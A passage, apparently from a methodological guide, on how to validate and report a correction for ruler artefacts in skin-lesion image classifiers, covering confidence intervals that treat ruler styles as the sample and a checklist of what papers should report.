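|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 5% to 85% |
| 4 | 200 | 8% to 82% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8% to 82% |
| 6 | 200 | 20% to 70% |
| 12 | 200 | 30% to 60% |

For a claim about rulers in general, the 800 pictures provide about as much evidence as 18 pictures that each show a different ruler. Moving two styles from fitting to testing would narrow the interval considerably, but it could weaken the correction. In the earlier example with many makes, the correction removes 60% of an unseen ruler's effect when it is fitted on six makes, but only 50% when it is fitted on four.

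Rahman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their control classifiers. Four controls for one feature shared the same training pairs, so they write that "the unit of validation is the concept, not the control".

Even the wide interval is valid only if the four rulers are a fair sample of the rulers in use. If the developer chose the four that were easiest to obtain, the true average could lie outside it. The interval also applies only to the average across rulers. With only four results that differ this much, a 95% range for the next ruler a clinic buys would run from 0% to 100%.

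### What a paper should report

- The origin of every exemplar, including its source photograph, style, pasting procedure and the tool or person that found and masked it.
- Which styles the researchers used for fitting, tuning and testing, and when they froze the correction.
- How they searched for duplicate photographs and repeated lesions or patients, and how many they found.
- The same-template score beside the held-out score.
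- Each style's effect before and after correction, with the number of pictures, including any that the network gets wrong only after the correction.
- The results for shuffled directions and for an unrelated pasted object.
- The size of the natural subset, how people found its photographs, and separate scores for each diagnosis.
- A confidence interval that treats styles as the sample, if the claim extends to styles the researchers did not test.
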